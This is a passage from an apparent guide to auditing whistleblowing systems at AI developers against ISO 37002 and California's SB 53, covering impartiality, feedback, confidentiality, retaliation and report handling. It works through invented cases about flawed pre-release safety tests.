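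The developer must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. This requirement is easier to audit than Vandekerckhove's advice to give feedback at each step, because the auditor only has to compare dates. If the reporter is anonymous, the developer also needs a two-way channel.

The duty closest to this audit's main question is to share "the disclosures and responses" from the process with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as sharing summaries. Companies may end up complying that way, but the word "summaries" does not appear in the statute. A one-line summary could leave out the key fact, while the full text could identify an anonymous author. A reasonable criterion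 is that the company may remove identifying details but must keep the alleged danger, the facts behind it and the company's response.

| | SB 53 | ISO 37002, in Vandekerckhove's account |
|---|---|---|
| Which reports | Those made through the required process, about catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53 | Any report within the scope the company has set |
| Who receives information | Officers and directors | Leadership, including top management and the board |
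| What they receive | Disclosures and responses | Operational information about the system |
| How often | At least once a quarter | No fixed interval |
| Urgent reports | No separate rule | Direct access for the whistleblowing function |
| Conflicts of interest | No duty to share with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing | Impartial handling throughout |

SB 53 is stricter than ISO 37002 about routine reporting. A company could follow the ISO recommendation to review operational information by showing its board a chart of case numbers and closing times, but that chart would not satisfy SB 53.

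However, a quarterly duty is of little help when a decision is only days away. Suppose a developer sends reports to its directors on the last day of each quarter. The engineer reports the wrong model version on Monday 5 April, and the release goes ahead on Friday 9 April. The directors receive the report on 30 June, 82 days after the release, and the company has still met its deadline. The engineer's first monthly update could also arrive weeks after the release. The person who approved the release may not be an officer.

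The exception for accused officers and directors also has a gap, because it removes the company's duty to share a report with the accused person but does not forbid the company from sharing it. An auditor can use ISO's principle of impartiality to add that prohibition. So for a large California developer, quarterly sharing works well as a minimum, and ISO 37002 provides the criteria for urgent reports and conflicts of interest.

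An auditor who finds a breach of SB 53 should call it "non-compliance", the term ISO 19011 uses for legal requirements, and present the finding as an opinion, since only a court can settle it. The consequences of a breach are not entirely clear. The legislature cut the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and AGORA describes the penalties as applying to the chapter on frameworks and transparency. Section 1107.1 does not set a fine, but it lets employees seek court orders and recover legal fees if they win. In a retaliation case, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway.

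### Who can carry out the audit

No one needs a licence to audit a company against ISO 37002, but one principle in ISO 19011 is that auditors should be independent of the activity they audit wherever practicable. At OpenAI, for example, the compliance team manages the reporting line and oversees the review of concerns, so it would be a poor choice to audit that work. An internal audit team that reports to the board would be better, and an outside firm would be better still if the company does not control its findings.

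ISO 19011 also says that people should take on audit work only if they are competent to do it. Its chapter on competence covers personal behaviour, knowledge and skills, but does not list the skills needed to audit a whistleblowing system. In the 2018 edition, ISO removed an annex on the competence needed for particular disciplines because there were too many to cover. The person commissioning the audit therefore has to decide which skills the team needs.

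A team auditing an AI developer needs someone who can write criteria, choose samples and judge whether the evidence supports a finding. It also needs an experienced investigator who would notice if an obvious witness had not been interviewed, and who can speak to whistleblowers without exposing them. These two people may not be able to tell whether an executive's answer about two model versions makes technical sense, so the team also needs a machine-learning specialist.

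ISO 19011 allows a "technical expert" to advise the audit team without acting as an auditor. This works best if the auditor asks a narrow question, such as "Does the executive's answer address the difference between the two versions?" Asking "Was the release safe?" would invite the expert to remake the company's decision, and the auditor would have no criterion to compare the answer with. Finding an independent expert may be difficult, since many of the people who know the field well have worked for the developer or a competitor, or hope to. The audit report should disclose such ties. It should also include any disagreement that the expert and the auditor cannot resolve with the company, because ISO 19011 recommends reporting unresolved differences of opinion.

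### Standalone or combined

In a combined audit, a team audits two or more of a company's management systems together. A developer might reasonably want one audit of compliance, AI management and whistleblowing, since the three share a clause structure and many documents. This costs less and takes less staff time than separate audits. It can also reveal problems that a narrower audit would miss, because an auditor who looks at both the whistleblowing records and the release records can check whether a concern in one appears in the other.

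Whistleblowing may get very little attention in an audit that covers several systems. A team with five days for three systems might spend half a day on the reporting channel and read only the policy and two closed cases. The compliance department may also both host the audit and handle the whistleblowing reports. A general conclusion that the company's compliance system works well can hide a serious failure in one part of it.

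Combining the whistleblowing audit with an audit of AI management is probably the best way to check whether safety concerns reach decision-makers, because the AI management audit gives the team a reason to examine release decisions. Combining it with an anti-bribery audit would save money but add little. The company and the auditor should agree in advance on separate whistleblowing criteria, a minimum number of case files and a separate set of findings. If the company will not agree to these terms, a standalone audit is safer. If no single firm has all the skills for a combined audit, ISO 19011 provides for a joint audit, in which two or more organisations audit the same company, so a firm experienced in investigations could work alongside one that evaluates AI models.

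## Testing trust, impartiality and protection

Impartiality requires, among other things, that the head of whistleblowing can reach any director. An auditor also needs to know who decides what happens to each report, whether the whistleblower gets a proper answer, and whether anyone retaliates against them. Any company can write a convincing policy on these points, so the most useful evidence comes from case files, system permissions and interviews.

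### Impartiality

Most of the guidance on impartiality is in clause 5. According to Speeki, under clause 5.1.1 the board should approve the whistleblowing policy, set objectives for the system, monitor management against those objectives and oversee the system's integrity. Clause 5.1.2 covers top management. According to Speeki's *Is your company bought in on the whistleblowing programme?*, executives' duties include ensuring an impartial investigation regardless of who sent the report, whom it concerns and what it implies. AI developers may find it hardest to ignore what a report implies, because a well-founded report can mean delaying a launch.

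Clause 5.3.2 covers the whistleblowing management function. Speeki's *Am I the right person to manage the whistleblowing programme?* quotes ISO as recommending that the function's staff have "competence, integrity, authority and independence" and direct, confidential access to top management and the board. Access is not confidential if the head of the function's messages to directors pass through an assistant in the chief executive's office.

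Vandekerckhove adds that the function's mandate must allow it to triage and investigate reports impartially. The auditor should check which decisions the function can make alone. If it can only recommend an investigation and the general counsel decides whether to open one, the auditor has to test the general counsel's impartiality too. The auditor can take ten closed cases, write down who made each decision and compare the names with the mandate.

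The auditor should also ask who appoints the head of the whistleblowing function, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Transparency International's *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2022) recommends that the head report directly to both the board and the chief executive and, in larger organisations, preferably not be an executive or a board member. An auditor who adopts these recommendations should label them as additions to ISO 37002.

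Speeki notes that someone can run the function alongside another job if this creates no conflict of interest. The company has to check this for each report. A deputy general counsel, for example, might be impartial about expenses fraud but not about a launch whose contracts they negotiated. Vandekerckhove's self-assessment tool therefore includes questions on whether the company keeps a list of people authorised to deal with cases, and whether it can change the list for a particular case. The auditor can ask for an example of someone stepping aside. If nobody has done so in three years, it's possible that no conflicts arose, but it's more likely that the company isn't checking for them.

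ISO also recommends that different people handle investigation and protection, as far as possible. The two roles can conflict because an investigator wants to question colleagues and see original documents, which can expose the reporter. Someone responsible for protecting the reporter can then object.

Clause 5.3.3 covers delegated decision-making. Few chief executives will personally decide whether to open an investigation, which expert to consult or whether to inform a regulator. Vandekerckhove says leaders should approve a documented process for such decisions. However, a deputy acting for an executive often depends on that executive for pay and promotion, so delegating a decision doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A reasonable criterion is that nobody should decide how to handle a report about a decision that they, or the person who appraises them, made or approved.

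Impartiality also applies to how the company treats the reporter's motives. Vandekerckhove cites research from Australia and New Zealand in which 28% of reports were clearly about integrity breaches, 30% were clearly personal grievances and 42% were mixed. For example, a researcher who thinks a biological weapons test is too weak may also be angry that a manager gave the test to someone else. The grievance gives the company an excuse to send the whole report to human resources. The auditor should read a sample of reports that the company reclassified as grievances and check whether anyone addressed the safety concerns.

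A company may have documents that suggest impartiality without being impartial in practice. It may have a policy of independent investigations, an organisation chart showing that the whistleblowing function reports to the board's audit committee, and a declaration signed by every executive each January that they have no conflicts of interest. But an executive who signs in January can't know whether a report made in April will create a conflict.

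### When the head of safety approved the decision

An AI developer's head of safety is an obvious person to receive safety concerns, because they understand the tests and may already have the staff's trust. But they may also have approved the tests or recommended the release. If our engineer reports that a test used the wrong version of a model, the head of safety could be assessing a complaint about their own decision. They could get this wrong even without a bad motive, because people find it hard to reassess a test result they recently accepted.

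Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules may not cover this case. Transparency International recommends a procedure for reports about the whistleblowing officer, and California's SB 53 has an exception for officers and directors accused of wrongdoing. The engineer has not accused anyone, so a rule that applies only to accusations would leave the head of safety in charge of the report. The rule should apply to anyone who made, approved or advised on the disputed decision.

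Keeping the report from the head of safety altogether would also be a mistake. If they have the authority to postpone the release, they need to know about the problem before Friday. A company that withheld the report for the sake of impartiality would have recorded the concern without telling someone who could act on it.

The head of safety should answer the concern but not control the case. They receive the substance of the concern and explain what they will do. Someone who had no part in the release decision triages the report, chooses the technical reviewer, judges whether the answer addresses the concern and closes the case. This person also needs the authority to delay the release, or immediate access to someone who has it, in case no answer arrives in time.

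The engineer needs a way to report that does not go through the head of safety. According to Speeki, clause 8.2 recommends at least one channel outside the management hierarchy. A separate web form is not outside the hierarchy if it automatically notifies the head of safety's deputy. The auditor can submit a test report, with the board's permission, and see who receives it. The auditor can also check the portal's permissions to see whether the head of safety can open, reassign or close a case about their own decision.

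At a small developer, everyone who could review the test may have worked on the model. Speeki says ISO recommends external investigators if the organisation cannot guarantee impartiality internally, but a company is unlikely to find, vet and brief one within a working week. It would have to choose reviewers and arrange their access to confidential material in advance. An auditor could reasonably ask to see its agreements with them.

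Staff who own shares may also benefit from a release, but excluding all of them might leave nobody to handle the report. It is more practical to exclude only people who took part in the release decision, and to ask the board to watch for broader commercial pressure. Directors may own shares too, so this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

### Trust

Someone who uses a whistleblowing channel has often already lost trust in their manager. Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips traced how people raised concerns in more than 800 cases. In nine out of ten, the person first tried their direct manager, and the most common response was neglect. Of the people who tried to raise a concern four times, half still made their fourth attempt inside the organisation. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that these people look for a more impartial recipient each time. If so, companies often get several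 chances to respond, and when the official channel doesn't reply, it repeats the treatment that led the person to use it.

Feedback is the main way to maintain that trust. Vandekerckhove refers to clauses 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3.1 for guidance on channels and feedback, and to clause 8.5 for closing a case. At each step, the company can tell the whistleblower what happens next and when, what outcomes are possible and what support is available. If it has to leave out details, it should say why. An automatic acknowledgement is fine as long as a personal message follows within a couple of days.

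A company can send a message at every step without telling the reporter anything useful. Here is how the engineer's case might look with poor and good feedback.

| Step | Message that tells the engineer little | Message that meets the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the report | "Thank you for speaking up." | Names the person handling the case, explains who will see the report and promises an update by Tuesday noon |
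| Assessing it | "Your report is under review." | Says that a reviewer from another team will compare the two model versions by Wednesday, and that the release could go ahead, change or wait |
| Addressing it | "We are taking appropriate action." | Says that the executive has the reviewer's findings and will decide on Thursday, and that the company cannot discuss any personnel matters |
| Concluding the case | "We did not substantiate your concern." | Explains how the versions differ, how the reviewer checked whether this affects the test, and how the engineer can challenge the answer |

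The auditor should read the actual messages rather than rely on a dashboard showing that 100% went out on time. Interviewing people whose reports the company did not uphold also helps. The auditor should choose whom to interview, because the company may favor satisfied reporters. The auditor can invite anonymous reporters through the portal so that nobody has to identify them.

For comparison, the EU Whistleblowing Directive allows seven days to acknowledge a report and a further three months to give feedback. If the engineer reports the problem on Monday 5 April, the company could acknowledge it on 12 April and give its first feedback on 12 July, 94 days after the release on Friday 9 April. Vandekerckhove warns that meeting the Directive's deadlines might be "too little too late". Transparency International recommends giving the first feedback once the assessment is complete or within three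 months of receiving the report, whichever is sooner, followed by an update at each main step and at least every three months.

ISO's guidance, as quoted by Speeki, is that organisations should complete each step "without undue delay" and within a "reasonable time frame". Speeki itself suggests a more specific target of acknowledging reports within three working days. For a technical safety disagreement, the auditor can treat the response time as reasonable if the reporter gets a substantive answer before the disputed decision takes effect, or an explanation of why this was impossible.

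### Explaining a negative answer

Vandekerckhove considers feedback just as important when the company does not substantiate a report. The company should say that it lacked evidence, or explain why the reporter may have misunderstood what they saw. If the law limits what the company can say about evidence or sanctions, it should warn the reporter early.

AI developers also have trade secrets and the security of unreleased models to protect. These are weak reasons to withhold a technical answer from an engineer who already has access to the model and the test. The company can keep disciplinary matters private and still explain how the two versions differ. It may have to say less to a contractor whose access has ended, but it should be able to tell them whether somebody repeated the test and whether the result changed.

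Transparency International goes further. It says the reporter should learn which allegations the company investigated, why it left any out, what limited the investigation and what it concluded about each allegation. The reporter should also be able to comment before the company treats the result as final. The chance to comment would be especially useful for technical concerns, because the engineer might notice that the reviewer also compared the wrong versions. A company worried about endless argument could allow one round of comments and reopen the case only if the reporter brings new evidence or a new argument that could change the result.

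Transparency International also recommends treating a failure to give feedback as a failure to perform a duty, and says it could sometimes be detrimental conduct. An auditor working from ISO 37002 should not assume that every missed message is detrimental conduct. But if the company promised to warn the engineer before revealing their name and then did not, its silence could cause harm.

### How channels appear trustworthy

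A company can handle reports well and still fail to convince people that it does. Vandekerckhove told GAN Integrity that people stay silent because they think reporting is unsafe or will make no difference, and that these two beliefs often go together. To study how organisations try to overcome this, Vandekerckhove and three colleagues interviewed people who ran whistleblowing channels at a British hospital, an engineering multinational, a bank and a government agency in Southeast Asia. They used a model of trustworthiness with three main parts: ability, meaning the people running the channel can do the job; benevolence, meaning they care about the person relying on them; and integrity, meaning they follow principles which that person accepts.

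Staff demonstrated their ability to potential whistleblowers by explaining in training how the channels worked. They showed benevolence by promising to protect people's identities, and integrity by promising to look into every matter and give feedback. At an AI developer, ability should also include technical understanding. A kind and well-organised case handler who cannot see why the model version matters will not reassure an engineer who reports a concern, so the handler needs quick access to someone with that understanding.

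The interviews showed that what reassures one group can worry another. A corporate ombudsman said that whistleblowers wanted someone open to any concern, whereas organisations did not want to pay for someone to listen to concerns forever and bring them all back inside. Staff who promised a whistleblower an investigation could seem less trustworthy to the manager of the department concerned. Vandekerckhove doubts that organisations can fully resolve these tensions. An auditor should therefore not treat a manager's complaint about the whistleblowing function as proof that it is biased, or managers' satisfaction as proof that it is fair.

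Staff often promised too much confidentiality at first to encourage people to report, then had to qualify the promise once an investigation began. One interviewee at the bank estimated that at least 15 people would be involved. Vandekerckhove found that the few staff who explained the limits from the start came across as more trustworthy. The observation comes from four organisations that the researchers chose because their systems seemed to work well, but it suggests an easy test, in which the auditor compares what the training slides promise about confidentiality with the number of people who opened each case file.

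The number of reports is a poor measure of trust. According to Speeki, clause 9.1.2 says an absence of reports should raise questions about whether the system is effective. But a fall in reports can also be a good sign. At an engineering company that Vandekerckhove studied after a major scandal, staff first preferred a channel for asking questions. As they saw that the company answered, more of them used the reporting channel. Reports later fell to a stable level, while local compliance staff noticed that more people were coming to them in person. The process took about seven years.

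A question channel could suit an AI developer well because an engineer could ask whether the safety framework requires a new test if the model changes, without suggesting that a colleague did anything wrong. An auditor who finds few reports should check whether staff are asking questions like this or raising concerns in person, and whether they get answers.

### Assessing the risk to the reporter

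Clause 8.3.2 covers assessing and preventing the risk of detrimental conduct. Vandekerckhove told GAN Integrity that the organisation should assess this risk as soon as a report arrives, because it is too late once the reporter feels the retaliation. The risk depends on the size of the reporter's team, whether they have raised the concern before, whether they asked about it in a meeting and whether they expect retaliation. Vandekerckhove's book adds questions such as who else knows about the problem, who might want to retaliate and whether the reporter is vulnerable, for example as a migrant worker.

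The engineer would score badly on most of these questions. They work in a team of four, and if they also asked about the model version in Monday's meeting, their colleagues are likely to guess who made the report. The engineer has even more to lose if their right to live in the country depends on their job.

A company that assesses risk only on paper might have a form in every file with "low risk" ticked and no sign that anyone asked the reporter. Vandekerckhove recommends having a documented set of protective measures ready to use. In the self-assessment tool, he asks whether organisations discuss the measures with the whistleblower and later review them together. Fewer than half of the organisations in the sample said they always discussed the measures with the whistleblower. The auditor should check when the company completed each assessment, what it offered the reporter and whether anyone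 contacted the reporter again after the case closed.

### Confidentiality in a small research team

Clause 7.5.5 covers confidentiality. ISO distinguishes between open, confidential and anonymous whistleblowing. In open whistleblowing, the person does not hide their identity. In confidential whistleblowing, the recipient knows who the person is but tells only those who need to know, unless the person consents to wider disclosure or the law requires it. In anonymous whistleblowing, the recipient does not know who the person is. People can often identify a confidential or anonymous reporter anyway, and Vandekerckhove lists small teams as one reason.

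Suppose six people knew which version of the model the test used. One is the executive who approved the result, another is the colleague who ran the test, and two were on holiday when the report arrived. Of the remaining two, one asked about the version in Monday's meeting. The company could remove the engineer's name from every document and still reveal their identity by mentioning the wrong version.

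The executive still has to learn about the problem to fix it. Vandekerckhove says the organisation should inform the reporter before their identity is likely to become known, and consider further protection. Some interviewees also asked the reporter how to investigate without revealing who had reported the problem. The engineer might suggest that the company check the model versions in all of that month's tests, so that the request doesn't point to one team. The engineer might also decide that stopping the release matters more than confidentiality, but this should be their decision.

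Presenting a check as routine can hide the source of a concern only if the company already carries out such checks regularly. If it has never checked model versions before, a sudden check will start people guessing about the source. A developer could therefore include version checks, which are sensible anyway, in its normal release process.

To test confidentiality, the auditor can remove the names from a few case files and ask an employee who is authorized to read them, but had no role in the cases, whether they could identify the reporters. This test could itself expose a reporter, so it is best done with closed cases whose reporters have consented. The auditor may learn more from access logs, which are also safer to examine. The auditor should also ask for the company's plan for breaches of confidentiality, including how it would respond to a manager who tried to find out who sent a report.

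If the engineer has already raised the problem openly, confidentiality offers little protection. The company then has to watch how people treat them.

### Harm that leaves little trace

ISO's definition of detrimental conduct covers acts and omissions, whether threatened, proposed or completed. It includes unintentional harm, because failing to prevent or minimise harm "by fulfilling a reasonable standard of care" also counts. For example, a case handler might forward the engineer's report without noticing that the document's properties contain the author's name. The company would have failed to take reasonable care even though nobody intended to retaliate.

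The definition excludes action to deal with a whistleblower's own wrongdoing or performance if this is unrelated to the whistleblowing. Managers need this exclusion so that they can still manage people who have made reports, but it also gives a manager who wants to retaliate an obvious excuse.

Vandekerckhove recommends presuming that any harm is connected to the report unless there is convincing evidence of an unrelated reason. The report only has to have contributed to the harm, not been its main cause. This guidance draws on the EU Directive as well as ISO 37002, and Safecall notes that the Directive reverses the burden of proof on retaliation. An auditor outside the EU should therefore write the presumption into the criteria and get the company to agree to it, instead of assuming that ISO's wording requires it.

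The presumption matters most for harms that are harder to prove than dismissal. A dismissal is an obvious change, and it normally has a date, a stated reason and a person who made the decision. AI researchers need large amounts of computing time for experiments, but a cut in that time is harder to prove. They rarely have a right to a fixed share, the company may move capacity between projects every week, and no one has to announce that the engineer will get less. The damage is also hard to see because it consists of experiments that the engineer never ran.

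| Possible harm | Evidence the company may have | Innocent explanation to check | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | A dated letter giving reasons | Redundancies or misconduct | How the company treated others in the same position |
| Less computing time | Usage logs, perhaps without any recorded decision | The project ended, or another model took priority | The person's share of the team's use before and after the report |
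| Removal from a project | A changed staff list or a chat message | A reorganisation, or the person's own request | Who else moved, and who suggested it |
| Loss of access to a model | Dated permission logs | Tighter security for everyone | Which colleagues kept their access |
| Exclusion from meetings | Calendar invitations | Smaller meetings | Invitations to colleagues with the same role |

Suppose the engineer used 1,000 processor-hours a week before the report and 300 a week one month after it, while the average for the rest of the team fell from 1,000 to 900. A 70% drop compared with 10% does not prove retaliation, but under the presumption the company has to explain the difference. It might show that the engineer's project was already due to end that month. A project plan written before the report would be convincing, but one written afterwards would need more support.

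The company can make such comparisons much easier by recording the reporter's projects, access and computing use when it assesses the risk to the reporter. This also protects honest managers. Someone might file a report because they expect a poor performance review, and a record of earlier concerns about their work would help the manager show that the review was unrelated. The people handling the case should keep the record themselves, since asking the manager for it could reveal who made the report.

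A manager may also say they did not know about the report. If true, this is good evidence that they did not retaliate, but it is not conclusive in a team where everyone can guess who made it. A manager who wrongly suspects the engineer's colleague could harm them instead. Since ISO 37002's protection also covers perceived whistleblowers, it makes sense to monitor how managers treat all four members of the team.

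### Putting the harm right

Clause 8.4.3 covers how to address detrimental conduct. According to Vandekerckhove, people without a conflict of interest should investigate the harm, and the organisation must remedy it unless there is convincing evidence that it was unrelated to the whistleblowing. The remedy aims to restore the conditions the harmed person would otherwise have had, including their position, salary, responsibilities and reputation. The organisation should also restore their access to training and promotion, pay for damages and withdraw any litigation against them. A written or public apology can mean a lot to the person.

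Returning the engineer to the same salary would not be enough if they had lost their project. The company could restore their access and give them extra computing time to make up for lost time. But if the model has already been released, the company can't give back their place on the team that tested it. It might offer an equivalent role on the next model, and should ask whether the engineer wants it. Moving someone to a better-paid job away from safety testing could look generous while preventing them from raising concerns about future releases.

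The auditor should look for completed remedies as well as a procedure for providing them. If the company has never found detrimental conduct, the auditor can present a hypothetical case and ask who would approve the compensation, where the money would come from and who could overrule the engineer's manager. If staff have to make up the answers during the interview, the company has not prepared for such a case.

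### The person accused and others involved

Clause 8.4.4 extends protection to the subjects of a report, and clause 8.4.5 to other people involved. Subjects keep the presumption of innocence, and Transparency International adds that they should receive assistance. The investigator must give them enough information to respond to the report without revealing who sent it. These two duties can conflict in a small team, because the colleague who ran the test may be able to tell from the question alone which engineer sent the report.

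This colleague may not have done anything wrong. If the company only wants to know whether the test result is valid, it should tell the colleague in writing that it is reviewing the test, not their conduct, and tell them promptly if that changes. An auditor can check the wording of the first message, because a formal notice from the legal department will feel like an accusation even if the company calls the process a technical review.

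The colleague's career can suffer even if the review finds no fault, for example if managers quietly stop giving them important tests. The company should check for this as it does for the engineer, and correct any rumours if the colleague agrees. Other people may need protection too, such as a witness who supplied the test logs or a researcher who supported the engineer in a meeting. The auditor should ask whether anyone assessed the risks to them, because they have a reason not to help if the company protects only the person who filed the report.

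## Following a report from receipt to closure

A company can protect the people who report concerns and still lose track of what they reported. Clause 8 of ISO 37002 covers how a company handles reports, in four steps. Each step should leave records that an auditor can read in date order. The invented case below illustrates all four.

A developer plans to release a model on Thursday 13 May. On Tuesday 4 May, a researcher reports a problem with the test of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. The researcher says the testers did too little elicitation, which means giving a model the tools, good instructions and several attempts it needs to show what it can do. The model had no software tools and only one attempt at each of 100 tasks, and it solved 18. The company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards if a model solves 40. Customers will be able to connect the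 model to tools from the day of release.

A committee discusses each release before the chief product officer makes the final decision. In this case, the committee meets on Wednesday 12 May. Everyone involved is honest and follows the company's procedures.

### Receiving the report

Clause 8.2 covers how reports come in. Vandekerckhove recommends more than one channel, but not so many that people get confused. In the self-assessment data, about 80% of organisations promoted email and in-person meetings as channels, 77% a web portal, 62% a telephone hotline and 22% a mobile app.

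A portal can number each report automatically, but someone has to enter emails and conversations into the register by hand, so those reports are easier to lose. They may also be the most valuable. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), from a vendor of reporting software, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median substantiation rate was 39% for web reports, 33% for hotline reports and 60% for reports made through other channels, mostly in person. Managers may register only the in-person reports that look serious, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, an auditor has good reason to ask how a concern raised with a manager gets into the register.

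For each report, the auditor should find the original text and attachments, the channel, the recipient's name, and the dates of receipt and registration. For an oral report, the company should have a recording, a transcript or minutes, and should have let the reporter correct anything it wrote down. The original text is especially important for technical concerns, because a handler who shortens the researcher's report to "concern about test quality" leaves out the missing tools and the release date.

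Late or incomplete registration is probably the most common failure at this step. The auditor might find a message dated 4 May attached to an entry dated 20 May, or a one-line summary with no attachment. If every entry in the register came through the portal, managers may not be forwarding the reports they receive.

In the invented case, the researcher files the report through the portal on the morning of 4 May, attaches the test settings and mentions the release date. The register stores the full text and a case handler replies personally the next day, so an auditor would find nothing wrong so far.

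### Assessing the report

Clause 8.3.1 covers triage, which according to Vandekerckhove is for working out how best to follow up a report, not whether to investigate it. Every report needs some follow-up under a documented process. The company therefore doesn't have to believe the researcher before it acts, and a case handler who knows nothing about elicitation doesn't have to judge whether the test was good enough.

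Vandekerckhove lists questions to consider at triage. Whistlelink's *Guidance for Assessing Reports of Wrongdoings* (2023), from another software vendor, has a longer list that covers many of the same points. *The Anatomy of a Whistleblowing Investigation* (2022), from the consultancy StoneTurn, adds a question about skills. None of these lists should be quoted as ISO's wording. The table combines the lists with the answers that two case handlers give on Thursday 6 May in the invented case.

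| Triage question | Listed by | Handlers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of wrongdoing is it, how often does it happen, and how senior is the person responsible? | Vandekerckhove, Whistlelink | One weak test by a junior tester, with no breach of policy alleged |
| Has it happened, or is it going to happen? | Vandekerckhove, Whistlelink | The test has happened, but the release has not |
| Has anyone reported it before? | Vandekerckhove, Whistlelink | No |
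| Is there an immediate risk to safety, human rights or the environment? | Vandekerckhove, Whistlelink | No, because customers do not have the model yet |
| Does the company need to protect evidence immediately? | Vandekerckhove, Whistlelink | Yes, so a handler copies the test logs |
| Is it a crime, or something the authorities need to know about? | Vandekerckhove, Whistlelink | No |
| Does it threaten the organisation's work or reputation? | Vandekerckhove, Whistlelink | Possibly, if the researcher is right |
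| What is the risk to the reporter? | Vandekerckhove | Moderate, with a separate assessment on file |
| Is it within the policy's scope, or does another procedure fit better? | Whistlelink | In scope, but technical review fits better |
| Does the company need to stop or suspend an activity immediately? | Whistlelink | Not on present evidence |
| Is the information first-hand, and can anything corroborate it? | Whistlelink | First-hand, and the logs confirm the settings |
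| Might someone report it outside the organisation? | Whistlelink | Unlikely |
| Does the company have the skills to investigate? | StoneTurn | Yes, but not in the whistleblowing team |

All these answers are reasonable, but together they make the report look less urgent than it is. Nobody is in danger on 6 May, so the handlers can truthfully say there is no immediate risk. But the release a week later will create the risk, which will then be much harder to remove.

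The handlers then set a priority based on the likelihood and severity of the harm, as ISO and Whistlelink both suggest. They give the report 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 out of 5 for severity, then multiply these to get 10 out of 25, which the company classes as medium priority. Work on a medium-priority report should start within ten working days, in this case by 20 May. The score does not take into account how soon the release is.

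The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy is to assess the safety significance of every allegation it receives about the activities it regulates, and to respond immediately if one involves an "overriding safety issue". An AI developer could have a similar rule for serious concerns about an upcoming release.

Whistlelink also suggests asking whether an investigation would affect business continuity. The answer helps with planning, but the auditor should check how the company used it. If an investigation might delay a launch, that is a reason to start it sooner, but someone under commercial pressure could treat it as a reason not to investigate at all.

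Vandekerckhove notes that an outside firm can do the first triage. The firm is unlikely to know the developer's release calendar, so the developer would have to share the relevant dates or check the firm's priorities itself.

Triage can have several outcomes, and a company can choose more than one. Between them, Vandekerckhove and Whistlelink list these:

- asking the reporter for more information
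- involving other functions, such as legal or health and safety
- taking preliminary measures, such as securing evidence
- starting to protect the reporter
- investigating
- referring the report to another procedure, or coordinating with that procedure
- informing the authorities
- concluding the case.

Neither list includes telling the person whose decision the report could change. A company could do this as a preliminary measure or by involving another function, but a handler who follows the lists could easily miss it.

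The auditor should find a dated triage form with the answers, priority, outcome, reasons and names of those who decided. Speeki says a common failure is informal triage, where handlers decide case by case without clear criteria or records. Signs of this include forms with an outcome but no reasons, forms completed on the day the case closed, and a register in which almost every report has the same priority.

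The handlers in the invented case refer the report to the technical review team, which can repeat the test. ISO 37002 was drafted with such referrals in mind. When Vandekerckhove described triage to GAN Integrity, one of the questions was which other procedure in the organisation could handle the matter.

### Addressing the report

Clause 8.4.1 covers how to deal with the reported problem, often through an investigation. Vandekerckhove says a credible investigation has enough resources, a well-defined scope and terms of reference that set out what, who, when, how and why. Investigators must avoid actual and perceived bias, and protect the evidence and the confidentiality of the reporter and the accused. StoneTurn adds that investigators should keep a clear audit trail.

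ISO has separate guidance on internal investigations. A draft published by the Bureau of Indian Standards says organisations can use the guidance to help implement ISO 37002, and lists independence first among its principles. According to ISO (2023), investigations help an organisation decide whether someone breached a law or policy, whether a concern is substantiated and what caused the breach. A technical concern can be substantiated even if nobody breached anything, so the terms of reference need to state the technical question explicitly.

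If the company had investigated the researcher's report, good terms of reference might have looked like this:

| Item | Terms of reference |
|---|---|
| What | Did the test understate what the model can do with the tools customers will have? |
| Who | A reviewer who did not design, run or approve the test |
| When | Covers the April test; findings due before the release committee meets on 12 May |
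| How | Repeat the 100 tasks with tools and ten attempts at each |
| Why | The chief product officer will rely on the result when deciding on the release |

"When" could mean either the period under investigation or the deadline, so the auditor should look for both. The auditor should also check resources, because a reviewer without access to the model or enough computing time can only comment on the paperwork.

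To preserve the evidence, the company needs to keep the exact version of the model and its instructions, tool settings and full answers, not just the summary score. Without the original model and settings, the reviewer couldn't tell whether a different result came from better elicitation or from a change in the model.

Interim measures in misconduct cases often target a person. Whistlelink gives the example of suspending the subject of the report. Suspension would be unfair to a tester who may just have made a poor choice. Delaying the release or launching without tools would reduce the risk without accusing anyone. A case handler usually can't order either measure, so they would have to ask someone who can, and that person would learn about the concern.

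An auditor should find the terms of reference, a conflict-of-interest check on the investigator, a log of who secured which evidence and when, interview notes, any interim measures the company considered, and the findings. A common failure is to investigate only the tester's conduct. The terms of reference then name a person and a policy but not the test. If someone wrote the scope after the interviews, they may have fitted it to the answers. If the evidence log starts a week after the tester heard about the report, somebody could have changed the evidence in the meantime.

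After a referral, many of these documents will be in another team's files, if they exist at all. In the invented case, the handler removes the researcher's name on Friday 7 May and sends the report and logs to the technical review team's shared queue. An automatic message confirms receipt. The review team aims to answer within 15 working days, by 28 May.

ICC says that concerns should swiftly reach those "most able to investigate the matter and empowered to remedy it". In the invented case, the review team can find out whether the test was too weak, but only the chief product officer can postpone the release.

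### Concluding the case

Clause 8.5 covers closing a case. Vandekerckhove says that after an investigation, the people handling the case document the findings and make recommendations to leaders. The recommendations can address disciplinary action, continued protection, lessons learned and changes to policy. If the investigation found wrongdoing, leaders decide how to correct it and how to monitor whether the correction works. The company also gives the reporter feedback and decides which records to keep.

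Suppose an investigation had found that the test was too weak. Repeating it with tools would correct that one result, but corrective action in ISO's sense would also remove the cause, perhaps through a rule that every test gives the model at least the tools that customers will have. Someone could monitor this by comparing the test settings with the product settings for the next three releases. The file should name that person and give a date for each check.

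Companies can fail at this step even after a sound investigation. INWO, the officer who reviews whistleblowing complaints about Scotland's health service, described a case in which a health board's action plan did not adequately address the investigation's findings and recommendations. The board also failed to tell the whistleblower what the recommendations were. An auditor can check for the same problem by comparing the action plan with the recommendations. For example, emailing the testers is not enough to complete a recommendation to test models with customers' tools. Another bad sign is a plan with no date for checking whether the action worked.

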